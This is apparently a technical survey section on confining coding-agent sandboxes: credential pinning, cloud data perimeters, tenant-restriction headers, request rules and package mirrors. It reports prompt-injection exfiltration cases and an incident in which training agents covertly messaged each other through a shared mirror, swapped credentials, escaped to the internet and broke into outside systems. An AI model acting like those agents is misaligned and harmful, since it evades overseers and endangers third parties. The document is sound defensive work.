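### Restricting the permitted account

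Pinning leaves all of the permitted account's functions available. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, November 2026) presents SplitBench, a system that also removes most of those functions. SplitBench is a framework for grading coding agents that may try to cheat on a benchmark. The agent works in an environment with at most two exits: a relay to the model's provider and, if the task needs any websites, a proxy with an allowlist.

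The agent has no provider key to misuse, because the relay attaches the credential to each request after it leaves the agent's environment. In its standard configuration, the relay accepts only inference requests, which send a prompt to the model and return its answer. This blocks access to the provider's file storage, where one run could leave objects for another run on the same account. It also blocks tools that the provider runs on its own machines, such as web search and code execution, because their traffic would never pass through SplitBench's proxy. An operator can switch those tools back on, but the network policy does not cover what they do.

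These restrictions seem to have little effect on coding performance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 of 180 tasks in two runs with the original graders, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 of 179 in both original runs, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the relay, because the agents solved every task afresh in each run and SplitBench also limited websites and installed software.

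SplitBench's security tests provide less evidence about the network controls. An adversarial agent completed 307 attempts to pass tasks without solving them, and none succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench. But the researchers had told the agent not to attack the relay or the proxy and not to post data to outside services, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the agent from working. They reviewed the relay and proxy code separately. The case for a relay that forwards only inference requests therefore rests on its design rather than on these tests.

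SplitBench checks only the host for every destination except the model's provider. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that allowing a domain gives the agent access to the whole service, and they place misuse of allowed services outside the system's scope. They call this a semantic gap because the policy lists destinations, whereas a task needs particular operations at those destinations. Checking individual requests would narrow the gap but would require the trusted proxy to inspect encrypted traffic.

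### What pinning requires

A proxy has to decrypt a request before it can check or replace the credential inside, so every program in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. Different programming languages look for certificates in different places, so simedw had to set five variables. If one is missing, some program will fail with an encryption error, and the agent may respond by switching off certificate checks. That may not get it past the sandbox, but the agent can also switch off the checks in code it writes for the user. Programs that accept only one particular certificate may reject the proxy's even when the settings are correct.

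Anthropic's deployment guidance describes two ways to avoid this interception. One setting makes Claude Code send its model requests straight to a relay, which can read them, add the key and pass them on. For other services, the customer can give the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself, so the agent never handles the connection. This is easier to secure than general web traffic, but each service needs a suitable tool.

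By default, Ghosh's proxy decrypts traffic only for hosts that have a stored key, and its certificate is valid only for those hosts. This reduces the harm a stolen certificate could do and avoids breaking other programs, but the proxy cannot check the account on any other encrypted connection.

The proxy also needs settings for how each service authenticates its customers. Some services read the key from the Authorization header and others from X-Api-Key, so Docker's configuration specifies the hosts, header and format for each service. It has built-in settings for eleven services, but the GitHub entry does not cover GitHub's npm package registry, which needs a separate key entry. In unencrypted requests, Docker's proxy neither adds the customer's key nor removes one that the program supplied, so it fixes the account only for encrypted traffic.

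The customer also has to trust the proxy, which may hold every key. In Anthropic's products, the virtual machine software and other established components held up, but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed in Cowork. That failure is a warning about pinning, which adds more custom code to the proxy.

Ghosh tested Tracekit Box with fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, and related checks. These found nine faults, six of them in the egress proxy. The most serious could have sent a real key to another site while the log named only the permitted host. Ghosh fixed all nine. Nobody has yet tested the system by putting a capable agent inside and telling it to escape.

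### Where pinning stops

Pinning cannot tie a request to an account if the service does not require one. A proxy could refuse all requests without a credential, but public package registries normally serve downloads to anyone, so this would block many installations. Some of these services can also pass data to a host outside the allowlist. Ghosh gives the example of the public proxy for packages in the Go programming language, which fetches packages from other hosts at its callers' request. The only remedy Ghosh offers is a shorter allowlist.

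Data can also leave through the permitted account if the service lets the account owner share content. A credential check cannot distinguish a private repository from a public one in the same account, yet anyone can read what the agent puts in the public one. Anthropic's deployment guidance says more generally that if an agent has broad credentials for an allowed domain, the customer must make sure the agent cannot use that domain to send data out or trigger other network requests.

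*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Copilot Cowork agent could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval, and that opening such a message could leak data to an outsider. The data could include download links from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, that work without a further sign-in. OneDrive creates these links for the account's legitimate user, so checking the credential would not reveal a problem. To prevent the leak, the proxy or the service would have to restrict sharing.

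Pinning also does not separate sandboxes that use the same account. One sandbox can leave data in the account's storage and another can collect it, which violates Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Houlamy and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which agents used shared credentials on a package mirror to pass notes between runs. This lack of separation matters most when the sandboxes work for different people or have different network rules.

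Sandboxes often share keys because it is convenient. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a network secret applies to every session in its environment, whoever started it. Docker makes a service's key available to all sandboxes by default, although the user can restrict it to one. Giving each sandbox its own key makes it easier to revoke access, but keys that belong to the same account may still give access to the same stored files. Using separate accounts avoids this problem, and so does using a relay that blocks access to stored files.

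## Cloud controls that keep data inside an organisation's own accounts

Cloud security teams had to deal with uploads to outsiders' accounts well before coding agents existed. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, has listed the problem since August 2019 as *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (T1537), in which attackers move a victim's data to an account they control on the same cloud service. A defender who watches for large transfers out of the cloud may miss this, because the attacker can make the transfer look like normal traffic by using the provider's ordinary APIs and internal addresses.

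Attackers have done this in several ways. Storm-0501 used Microsoft's standard copying tool to copy data from its victims' cloud environments to its own. Others backed up a victim's cloud systems and moved the backups to separate accounts. For that method, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1537 Transfer Data to Cloud Account Mappings* cites a July 2018 US indictment concerning the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Attackers can also create sharing links that work without a sign-in, much like the OneDrive links in the Copilot Cowork leak.

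MITRE lists four mitigations: data loss prevention, network filters that block transfers to untrusted virtual networks, limits on external sharing in services such as SharePoint and Google Drive, and giving each account only the permissions it needs. The last two do little against the leak to Depot. That upload uses the outsider's key, which has whatever permissions the outsider gave it, and the customer's sharing settings don't apply to the outsider's account. A network filter could stop the upload if it could identify the account involved. Cloud providers know which customer owns each credential and storage bucket in their own services.

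### AWS's data perimeter

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers use this information to build what it calls a data perimeter. According to AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters*, the perimeter is meant to let only trusted identities access trusted resources, and only from expected networks. Trusted identities are the users and roles (sets of permissions that a person or program can take on) in the customer's accounts. Trusted resources are things the customer owns, such as storage buckets. Expected networks are the customer's data centres and its virtual private clouds (VPCs), which are private networks inside AWS. All three definitions also include AWS services when they act for the customer.

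The customer groups its accounts into an "organization" with its own ID and writes three kinds of policy. A service control policy limits what the organisation's identities can do, wherever they connect from. A resource control policy limits who can use the organisation's resources. An endpoint policy limits what can pass through a VPC endpoint, a private connection from the customer's network to an AWS service. These policies limit access but don't grant it, so an identity still needs ordinary permissions.

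Only the endpoint policy can block an upload made with an outsider's key to an outsider's bucket. The other two policies don't apply because the customer owns neither the key nor the bucket. The customer does own the endpoint, so AWS can identify whose policy to enforce. In the Claude Cowork leak, Anthropic had no such evidence of whose policy to enforce.

AWS publishes an example endpoint policy that requires both the caller and the resource to belong to the customer's organisation. AWS checks both conditions for every request that goes through the endpoint and refuses the request if either fails.

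### Four requests through one endpoint

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in its VPC, and the agent's sandbox reaches Amazon's storage service, S3, through an endpoint. If the agent's code makes four requests, an allowlist containing the shared S3 host would permit them all.

| Request | Caller | Bucket | Caller condition alone | Resource condition alone | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
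| Backup | Company's identity | Company's | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Misdirected backup | Company's identity | Outsider's | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Leak | Outsider's identity | Outsider's | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dataset download | Company's identity | Public, owned by a third party | Permit | Refuse | Permit |

The misdirected backup is possible because the owner of an S3 bucket can write a policy that lets other organisations' identities upload to it. AWS gives the example of a developer who sets up a personal bucket to accept corporate credentials. The resource condition stops this upload because the bucket belongs to somebody else, whereas credential pinning would allow it because the credential is a corporate one.

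Either condition stops the leak, as long as it names the company's organisation. In its whitepaper on data perimeters, AWS warns customers not to write an endpoint rule that only checks whether the caller and the resource belong to the same organisation. The outsider's key and bucket belong to the same organisation, so that rule would allow the leak.

The resource condition alone gives the same results as both conditions together in all four cases. The caller condition is needed when someone on the company's network uses an outsider's credential to access the company's own bucket, a case not in the table. AWS also describes putting the caller condition on the endpoint and the resource condition in a service control policy. The endpoint then stops the leak, and the policy stops the misdirected backup. AWS recommends repeating the resource condition on the endpoint as an extra layer of defence.

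The resource condition blocks the company's legitimate dataset download because it cannot distinguish a public dataset from an outsider's private bucket, since both belong to someone else. AWS considers part of this loss a benefit, because public buckets can also contain malicious software.

To restore the download, the company can add an exception for the dataset's bucket. For a partner's bucket, AWS recommends checking the account that owns it as well as its name. Otherwise, if the partner deleted the bucket, someone else could create one with the same name and inherit the exception. AWS's sample exceptions allow every operation on the listed buckets, so a company that only needs to download a dataset would have to narrow them.

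Many public downloads carry no credential, so they also fail the caller condition. AWS suggests allowing anonymous downloads while requiring a credential for every other S3 operation. If the company doesn't know the bucket names in advance, such as when staff browse websites that store their images in S3, AWS suggests a separate endpoint for the networks that need this access. A coding agent's sandbox could then stay on the stricter endpoint.

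### Google's and Microsoft's perimeters

Google's equivalent is VPC Service Controls. An administrator defines a service perimeter around chosen projects and networks and specifies which Google services it protects. According to Google Cloud, data can move freely within the perimeter, but Google blocks communication with those services across the perimeter unless a rule permits it. Rules can be based on the caller's identity, device and network.

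In the four-request example, Google would permit the backup if the company's bucket were inside the perimeter. It would refuse the other three requests because a virtual machine inside the perimeter cannot use buckets outside it. An egress rule could allow the dataset download. Google says one purpose of the product is to let clients with access to sensitive data read public datasets but not write to them.

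The perimeter also covers copies between buckets. When a program asks Google to copy a file from one bucket to another, the file never passes through the customer's proxy, but Google refuses the copy if either bucket is outside the perimeter. The perimeter also protects against stolen credentials, since a thief cannot use them from an unauthorised network to reach the data inside.

Microsoft's network security perimeter for its Azure cloud has a narrower role. It filters public traffic to and from services that Microsoft runs for the customer, such as storage accounts and key vaults. Administrators can base inbound rules on the sender's network address or Azure subscription (a billing and management unit), and outbound rules on the destination's host name. The rules cover only the customer's own instances of these services, so they don't govern a request from a virtual machine to an outsider's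 storage account. To stop the leak or the misdirected backup, the customer would need a separate control on the virtual machine's network. The outbound rules also can't distinguish between tenants that share a host name.

### Headers that name the permitted organisations

Perimeters work within one provider's cloud. For other services, a company can sometimes have its proxy add a tenant-restriction header, a line in each request that lists the organisations whose accounts the company permits. The service then refuses any request whose credential belongs to an organisation that is not on the list.

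The proxy must decrypt the traffic to add the header, just as it must for credential pinning. But it doesn't need a record of which credential belongs to which sandbox or where each service's requests carry the credential, because the service checks the account. This is less precise than pinning, since any account in a permitted organisation passes.

The agent's code could send its own header listing the outsider's organisation. Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions* therefore tells administrators to have the proxy override any user-supplied value. Anthropic gives the same instruction and warns against a proxy that adds the header only when it is missing. For Claude for Government, Anthropic tells customers to remove any copy of the header sent by the client, then add their own. The header can only narrow access, so an agent still needs valid credentials for an organisation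 on the list.

The following services document such a header:

| Service | What the check covers | Who can use it, or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Web, API and git requests to github.com | Enterprises that manage their users' accounts; Copilot has a separate policy |
| Claude | Web, desktop app, API keys and OAuth tokens | Enterprise plans and Console organisations |
| ChatGPT | Traffic to chatgpt.com and its subdomains | Enterprise and Team workspaces |
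| Microsoft 365 | Sign-in through Microsoft's identity service | Data access needs further controls |
| Google Cloud | Requests to supported Google Cloud services | An option allows Cloud Storage reads from any organisation |

GitHub's control became generally available in September 2025, when *Enterprise access restrictions with corporate proxies is now generally available* (2025) described it as covering web and API access. A month later, *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises* (2025) described it as also covering git requests and letting a company list up to 20 enterprises. The control works only with enterprises that control their users' accounts, so a developer's personal account fails the check. In its current documentation, GitHub suggests that companies may want to exempt staff who need to sign in to create support tickets, but an agent's sandbox doesn't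 need that exemption.

Anthropic validates the header for Claude on requests that use API keys as well as on web sign-ins. If Cowork's traffic goes through a company proxy that adds the header, Anthropic should refuse an upload under an outsider's API key, the kind of credential used in the Cowork leak. The header would not help with claude.ai's code containers, because their requests never reach the customer's proxy.

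*Configure Custom Headers* (2026), from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists services whose headers Microsoft's own network product can add. The ChatGPT entry covers only chatgpt.com and its subdomains, while the Claude entry also includes Anthropic's API host. A header for a chat product may therefore not apply to programs that call the same vendor's API on a different host.

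The strict setting of Google's header applies the restriction to every request, which can break websites that keep their images in public Google storage. The other setting allows reads of anyone's Cloud Storage data but restricts all other operations to the listed organisations. In the four-request example, it would permit the dataset download but refuse both uploads to the outsider's bucket. Google Cloud's *Examples of organization restrictions* also shows how to admit a vendor's organisation alongside the company's own.

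### Why Microsoft's sign-in check misses a copied credential

Microsoft's tenant restrictions show why the timing of the service's check matters. In the original version, the company's proxy adds a header listing the permitted tenants to sign-in traffic. According to Microsoft, its identity service, Entra ID, issues access tokens only for those tenants. In version 2, the company stores its policy with Microsoft, and the header identifies the company and the policy.

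If the proxy adds the tenant restrictions header, both versions of tenant restrictions protect only the sign-in. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* warns that someone could obtain a token elsewhere, copy it to a company device and use it there. An attacker can do much the same to an agent by putting a credential in hostile text that the agent reads. The agent then uses the outsider's account without signing in, so Entra ID has no sign-in to block.

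Microsoft has stronger controls that check access to data as well as sign-in, but they cover fewer services and devices. On company-managed Windows devices, they protect SharePoint Online, Exchange Online and Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft 365 data. The documentation for Azure's Chinese cloud calls this protection a preview. It works for programs that use Windows' own networking functions. Microsoft tells administrators to block other programs, such as Chrome, Firefox and PowerShell, from reaching its services. A Linux sandbox behind a company proxy gets only the sign-in check.

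Global Secure Access, Microsoft's managed network service, can add the policy information to traffic from any operating system. Microsoft says the service's check on data access covers only Microsoft Graph. Tenant restrictions also don't apply when users sign in to their own organisation's tenant, or when guests use that tenant. Separate settings control what the organisation's own accounts can do in other tenants, so an organisation that wants to stop something like the misdirected backup has to configure those too.

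The controls compare as follows:

| Control | Who checks | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS endpoint policy | AWS | Organisation that owns the caller and the resource | On each request through the endpoint |
| Google service perimeter | Google | Location of the resource, plus the caller's identity, device and network | On each request to a protected service |
| Azure network security perimeter | Microsoft | Sender's address or subscription; destination's host name | When public traffic enters or leaves the customer's resource |
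| GitHub, Claude or Google Cloud header | The service | Permitted organisations in the header and the account making the request | On each covered request |
| Microsoft tenant restrictions through a proxy | Microsoft Entra ID | Header and the account's tenant | At sign-in |

All five depend on the provider to identify its customers correctly and keep their accounts apart, which the customer has to take on trust.

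### Traffic that takes another route

An endpoint policy applies only to requests that pass through the endpoint. A VPC endpoint handles only requests to AWS services in its own region, so a request to a bucket in another region would bypass it. AWS suggests either routing such requests to an endpoint in the other region or blocking them at a proxy, which can usually read the region from the host name without decrypting the traffic. AWS also advises customers to block all other internet access except to the services they need.

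The same problem affects laptops, where many developers run coding agents. AWS gives the example of a laptop that stores data while on the company network, then joins public Wi-Fi and sends it to a personal bucket. A permanent connection to the company network reduces the risk, but AWS concedes such measures are not foolproof. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, AWS suggests staff work on remote machines that stay inside the controlled network.

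Azure does not apply the perimeter's rules to traffic through private endpoints, which connect a customer's virtual network directly to a service. Microsoft considers this traffic highly secure. If a sandbox reaches the company's storage through a private endpoint, its access therefore depends on the storage account's ordinary permissions and whatever controls the company has placed on its network.

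Some services can also be reached by a route that the perimeter doesn't cover. Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* says the perimeter protects the administrative API of its managed SQL databases but not direct connections to a database. AWS likewise tells customers to use firewalls for databases that don't rely on its identity system. For Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs, Google guarantees its egress rules only for traffic that uses a special restricted address. That address also lets a customer block Google services that the perimeter doesn't support.

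### Services that write or share data for the customer

Data can also leave when a cloud service acts on the customer's behalf. Athena, AWS's tool for querying stored data, can write its results to a bucket owned by someone outside the organisation. Companies often need to exempt AWS services from their access controls, but AWS warns that exempting every service would also allow these outside writes. It recommends naming the individual services that may reach outside resources.

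Google documents a similar gap in its video-analysis service, which can write results to a bucket outside the perimeter. It advises customers to make sure the output bucket is inside. Google also exempts some features of Ads Data Hub, an advertising product, because they need to export user data to work. In certain cases, older storage logs can reach destinations outside the perimeter even when Google has denied the access they record.

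The resource condition does not stop a program from sharing some of the company's resources with an outside account. If a program changes the settings of a company disk snapshot so that an outsider's account can copy it, AWS checks only that the snapshot's owner belongs to the company's organisation, so the condition passes. The outsider's account appears only in the new settings. AWS tells customers to forbid the sharing operation itself, except for a few privileged users, or to watch for changes and reverse them. The same applies to machine images and to logs that a customer can send to another account.

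This is close to the backup method in MITRE's catalogue. It also shows why AWS describes the perimeter's rules as "coarse-grained access controls". An agent that only needs to store files should have no permission to share snapshots, and the company has to set that permission separately.

### Provider-owned resources, signed links and metadata

Providers exempt some of their own resources from the rules or require customers to do so. AWS stores operating-system packages and other software in buckets that it owns, and a strict resource condition would block access to them. Google makes more than 30 groups of software repositories available to every project regardless of its perimeter. These are read-only, so an outsider cannot use them to receive uploaded data. Whether AWS's exceptions also prevent this depends on how the customer writes them.

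Signed links complicate checks on the caller because the signature in the link lets anyone who has the link perform an operation without signing in. Google checks the identity of whoever signed the link, not whoever uses it. It also checks the network the request comes from, and refuses requests from outside the perimeter unless a rule permits them. Azure rejects its version of signed links for traffic within a perimeter and under inbound rules based on subscriptions. On AWS, one deployment tool sends progress signals through a signed link to a bucket that AWS owns, so customers who use the tool have to add an exception to the endpoint policy.

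Public data may also remain available for a while after a customer turns on a Google perimeter, because Google and other networks keep temporary copies of public files that people can read until the copies expire.

The most basic limit is that Google Cloud designed its perimeters to control the contents of resources, such as stored files, but not to comprehensively control the movement of metadata, such as bucket names. In some cases, users can read and copy metadata without a perimeter check, and Google recommends using ordinary access permissions to limit this. Unchecked metadata can serve as one of Lampson's storage channels, so the perimeter falls short of confinement even if it blocks every unauthorised file transfer.

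### What managed agent sandboxes get by default

The major clouds extend these controls to some of their AI services, but customers have to set them up. Google fully supports perimeters for Agent Runtime, its managed environment for running agents, and for the wider Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. A perimeter protects only the services an administrator specifies, so an agent running on Google's platform does not get this protection by default.

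Microsoft lists Foundry, its AI development platform, as generally available with Azure network security perimeters. It lists the separate Azure OpenAI service as a preview and advises against using previews for production work. A resource that joins a perimeter starts in transition mode by default, which helps administrators study existing traffic. An administrator has to select enforced mode before the perimeter denies outside traffic by default.

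AWS customers have to write their own perimeter policies and make sure they cover the agent's traffic. Some general-purpose AWS services, including Lambda and SageMaker notebooks, can run code in networks that AWS owns, where its traffic doesn't pass through the customer's endpoint. A service control policy can still stop the code from using the company's identity to upload to an outsider's bucket, but it doesn't apply to uploads under the outsider's identity. A company that runs agent code on such a service therefore needs to connect it to a VPC, and AWS provides settings to enforce this for Lambda.

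Narasimha proposes stricter defaults for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers that all three clouds offer. The sandbox that runs generated code holds no cluster credentials and typically has no external network access. The agent runs separately and can contact only DNS, the model and a gateway to its tools. If a task needs the internet, its traffic requires approval and goes through a proxy that inspects it. Narasimha presents this as a reference design and does not measure how well it works. Whoever sets up the cluster has to apply it.

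A customer that uses a model through its own cloud account may be able to put the model's API, its storage and its private software repositories inside one perimeter. That would remove several shared services from the sandbox's list of outside destinations. The perimeter would not control access to GitHub or a public package registry, because Google's service perimeters do not block third-party services on the internet.

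## Read-only access, request rules and package mirrors

When customers can't fully control whose account a request reaches, as with GitHub or a public package registry, they can still limit what the request does. The proxy can block all write requests or allow only certain operations. For packages, customers can also replace the public registry with an internal copy.

### Allowing only reads

Every HTTP request has a method, which names the kind of operation. GET downloads something, HEAD fetches only the headers that describe it, and OPTIONS retrieves the list of methods the service accepts. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually create, change or remove something. According to OpenAI, customers who turn on internet access in the cloud version of Codex can restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This separate setting applies in addition to the domain list.

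*Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar "limited" mode for Codex on a user's own machine, in which the proxy refuses writes even to hosts on the allowlist. The proxy also turns off SOCKS5, a general way of relaying connections, because it can't read the encrypted contents to check that an operation is read-only. HTTPS encrypts the request method too, so a proxy has to either decrypt a request or refuse it.

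A read-only rule stops the leak to Depot without checking whose key the request carries. It also stops an agent from publishing private data as an npm package. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, an agent reads a GitHub issue and runs a script from it that sends details of the project's latest commit to an outside server. The script uses POST, so the rule would block the request even if the server were on the allowlist.

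The rule also blocks the customer's own backup and some requests that change nothing. Programs send prompts to a model's API with POST, and git's usual HTTPS protocol uses POST even to download a repository. If a customer exempts a whole host to allow these requests, code in the sandbox can upload to that host again.

A read request also sends information to the service. The agent chooses the address it requests, including any file name or search terms, and the service receives that text even if nothing exists at the address, so the provider can always read it. Another tenant can read it only if the service reveals something about the requests it receives. OpenAI's August 2026 report on a security incident in its research environment describes agents in training that passed messages by putting them in web addresses, which a shared index page stored. Blocking uploads would not prevent this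 if the service stored and displayed requested addresses, because download requests contain addresses too. The more addresses the agent can choose from, the more information each request can carry.

HTTP methods are also only a convention. A service can change stored data in response to a GET, so the customer has to trust that the service's read operations leave no data that other tenants can see.

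### Allowing listed operations

A more precise rule checks the method and path together, so it can permit one kind of write and refuse the rest. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) designed such rules for browser agents, which work by clicking and typing, in *ceLLMate*. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands, so a rule about clicks is of little use. The requests that clicks produce are easier to interpret. On GitLab, for example, a POST to a particular address adds a login key to the user's account.

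In ceLLMate, a website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that matches requests to named actions such as "view cart" or "place order". A policy then allows an action, denies it or allows it under a condition, such as an order costing less than $50. A counter can also limit the agent to one such order, so that it can't place two $49 orders. Meng and colleagues contrast this with Google's defences for browser agents, which give an agent either read-only or read-and-write access to a site.

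ceLLMate uses a language model to choose policies for each task from a set written in advance. The model receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so a hostile web page can't influence its choice. The user confirms the result, and the permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them. On 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, the three models tested chose exactly the right policies in 201 to 207 cases. Some mistakes only blocked part of the task, but others gave the agent more access than it needed.

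The ceLLMate paper tested enforcement with 12 scripts that behave like an agent wholly under an attacker's control. The policy allowed the agent to read and write GitLab issues, and the scripts tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or give the attacker access. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap.

All of those attacks needed an action that the policy did not allow, so the test shows that ceLLMate enforces its policies but does not measure how much an attacker could do within them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that if a policy allows comments on issues, ceLLMate does not check what the comments contain. An agent could put private data in a comment on a public issue. ceLLMate also adds no protection for actions missing from the sitemap. Meng and colleagues built their GitLab sitemap by hand, and it covers 51 operations.

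For coding agents, *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) attaches the rules to credentials. Like Ghosh's proxy, its proxy replaces a placeholder with the real credential, but it checks the request's method and path, as well as the host, against that credential's list. A GitHub token might work for reading and posting in one organisation's repositories but not for deleting an issue or creating a public code snippet. The proxy converts each path to a standard form before checking it because the same path can be written in several ways.

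Zhao tested Aegis OS with ten attacks that misused a stored credential or a permitted request. Four sent the credential to allowlisted hosts it was not meant for, four attempted forbidden operations on GitHub, and two put secrets inside otherwise permitted requests. Aegis OS refused all ten, and all ten succeeded when Zhao switched off the component that had blocked them, which also includes a content scanner. Zhao wrote the attacks with that component in mind, and notes that the results show each mechanism works as specified but don't rule out ways around it.

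Unlike the Claude Cowork leak, none of the ten attacks used an outsider's own key. Every Depot account uses the same paths, so a path rule applies to all of them equally. Suppose the customer's rule allows downloads but restricts uploads to /backups. The table adds a fourth request, in which the agent uses the customer's own key to make a stored file public.

| Request | Credential | Read-only rule | Rule for methods and paths | Credential pinning | What the customer wants |
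|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Customer's | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Backup to /backups | Customer's | Refuse | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Leak to /backups | Outsider's | Refuse | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Make a file public | Customer's | Refuse | Refuse | Permit | Refuse |

Requiring both the path rule and credential pinning gives the customer the right result in all four cases, which no single rule does. Even then, the agent decides what goes into each permitted write. Zhao describes an agent that is allowed to post issues and, on an attacker's instructions, pastes proprietary source code into one. If outsiders can read the issues, they get the code.

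### Replacing a registry with a mirror

A package mirror is an internal copy or cache of a public registry. The sandbox requests packages from the mirror, which downloads any it doesn't have from the registry. The sandbox needs no connection to the registry, so the agent can't publish there under anyone's account. In Lampson's terms, a customer can confine the mirror but not the public registry, because only the mirror runs on the customer's own machines.

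A mirror that fetches packages on demand still passes the names of new packages to the registry, so an agent can send a message out in the names it requests. The mirror also has the internet access that the sandbox lacks, so a flaw in the mirror can give the agent a way out. Sandboxes that share a mirror may also be able to reach each other through it.

### How agents used OpenAI's mirror to communicate

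In its research environment in 2026, OpenAI trained and tested models in separate containers, many of which had no direct internet access. These containers were meant to install packages from internal mirrors, including one that ran JFrog's Artifactory. That mirror was therefore a permitted destination. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential for it, which allowed writing as well as downloading.

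On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the mirror asking for it. Agents exploring the mirror the next day found such notes and began to leave their own. The notes grew into a message board, which agents used to ask for files and information, and later to share commands, results and credentials. The shared credential let them post and read messages without exploiting any flaw.

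OpenAI staff saw parts of this early on. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the mirror to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Heavy use by the agents took the mirror down on 4 July. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts with known flaws and restricted the types of request that agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. On 8 July the messages reappeared, in the mirror's folder structure instead of in files. The agents then developed conventions for sorting messages, sharing tools and resolving conflicts.

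According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board when they made the July changes. They were responding to a security breach of the mirror, so the changes are not a fair test of how well request rules can stop messages when designed to do so. The changes do show that a rule can block the part of a service that agents have been using but leave open another part that they can use just as well.

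From late May, agents also exploited flaws in the mirror to reach the internet, and in July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Houlamy and colleagues point out that restricting only destinations could not have prevented the messages or the break-out, because both went through a service the agents were permitted to use.

The board also remained after the runs that wrote to it had ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different model, found secret keys that earlier agents had left in a part of the mirror's cache that required no sign-in to read. The next day, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 sections of the mirror that agents had used for messages. OpenAI later removed the mirror from the environment.

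Much of the pressure to communicate came from tasks the agents could not complete. In the cybersecurity evaluation behind the July events, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

An internal mirror becomes a multi-tenant service once several sandboxes can write to it. OpenAI's containers kept the agents' files and processes separate, but the mirror gave them shared storage. Credential pinning would not have helped because every workload held the same credential. The sandboxes also shared network access in effect. In May, one experiment had web access and another did not, but data from the offline sandbox could reach the online one through a note on the mirror.

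Blocking file uploads to a shared mirror closes only one of Lampson's storage channels. Anything else that one sandbox can change and another can observe is also a channel, even if it doesn't look like a message. In Saltzer's 1975 example, the channel was only the number of objects a program had created.

### Separate, read-only and prefetched mirrors

A customer can remove the shared storage in several ways, which differ in what data can still leave the sandbox and in how much they hinder the agent's work.

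| Design | What can pass between sandboxes | What reaches the public registry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mirror that sandboxes can write to | Any data | Names of packages the mirror lacks | None to the agent |
| Shared read-only mirror that fetches on demand | Nothing by upload, but requests can change what the mirror has cached | Names of packages the mirror lacks | Agents can't publish packages internally |
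| Separate mirror for each sandbox, deleted afterwards | Nothing through the mirror's stored files | Names of packages the mirror lacks | More storage and repeated downloads |
| Snapshot fetched before the agent starts | Nothing through the snapshot, if each sandbox has its own copy | Nothing from the agent | Packages nobody foresaw are missing |

A shared read-only mirror needs the least change to an existing set-up. The customer has to remove write access from the credential and from any part of the mirror that accepts requests without a credential. But a mirror that fetches on demand stores what it fetches, so even a read changes its state, and other sandboxes may be able to detect that change.

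Separate mirrors avoid this problem but require more infrastructure. They must be completely separate, because two mirrors that keep their files in the same underlying store may still share state. They also don't stop package names from reaching the registry, or fix flaws that let an agent use the mirror's own internet connection.

A prefetched snapshot deals with both, because nothing needs to contact the registry once the agent starts. Codex's cloud version works this way by default, with internet access only during set-up. Before the agent starts, OpenAI also removes any secrets the customer has configured. The set-up phase needs care, because a malicious package that runs code during installation would have access to both the secrets and the internet.

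The drawback is that the customer has to know in advance what the agent will need. If a package is missing, the agent has to do without it, build a substitute or stop and ask, and Boundary-Bench found that agents put a lot of effort into such workarounds. The customer can reduce the problem by fetching every package the project declares and the tools its tests use. Tasks that add new dependencies would need a second set-up phase, in which a person or a fixed rule decides what to download.

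Codex treats web search in a similar way. By default, its search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says it does this to reduce exposure to prompt injection, but it still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. A search also doesn't contact the website, so the site's operator receives nothing from the agent, though the search terms still go to OpenAI.

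### What OpenAI changed

In the August report, OpenAI announced a new design for its research environment, in which technical controls will prevent high-risk or untrusted workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. This is close to Lampson's transitivity, since the restriction covers the services a sandbox can call as well as the sandbox itself. The workloads involved in the incident had no direct internet access beforehand, and OpenAI acknowledges that this was not enough when they could reach and exploit shared services.

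High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Both layers limit internal and external destinations. If an agent defeats the sandbox's controls, the cluster's should still work. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

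OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services these workloads can still reach, so that none of them offers a less protected route around the boundary. The report does not specify which of these measures applies to package installation, or whether each sandbox will get its own storage. Isolating a mirror from the internet would not stop sandboxes from leaving messages on it. OpenAI plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs as a reason to escalate an incident, which would help staff notice such messages but would not prevent them.

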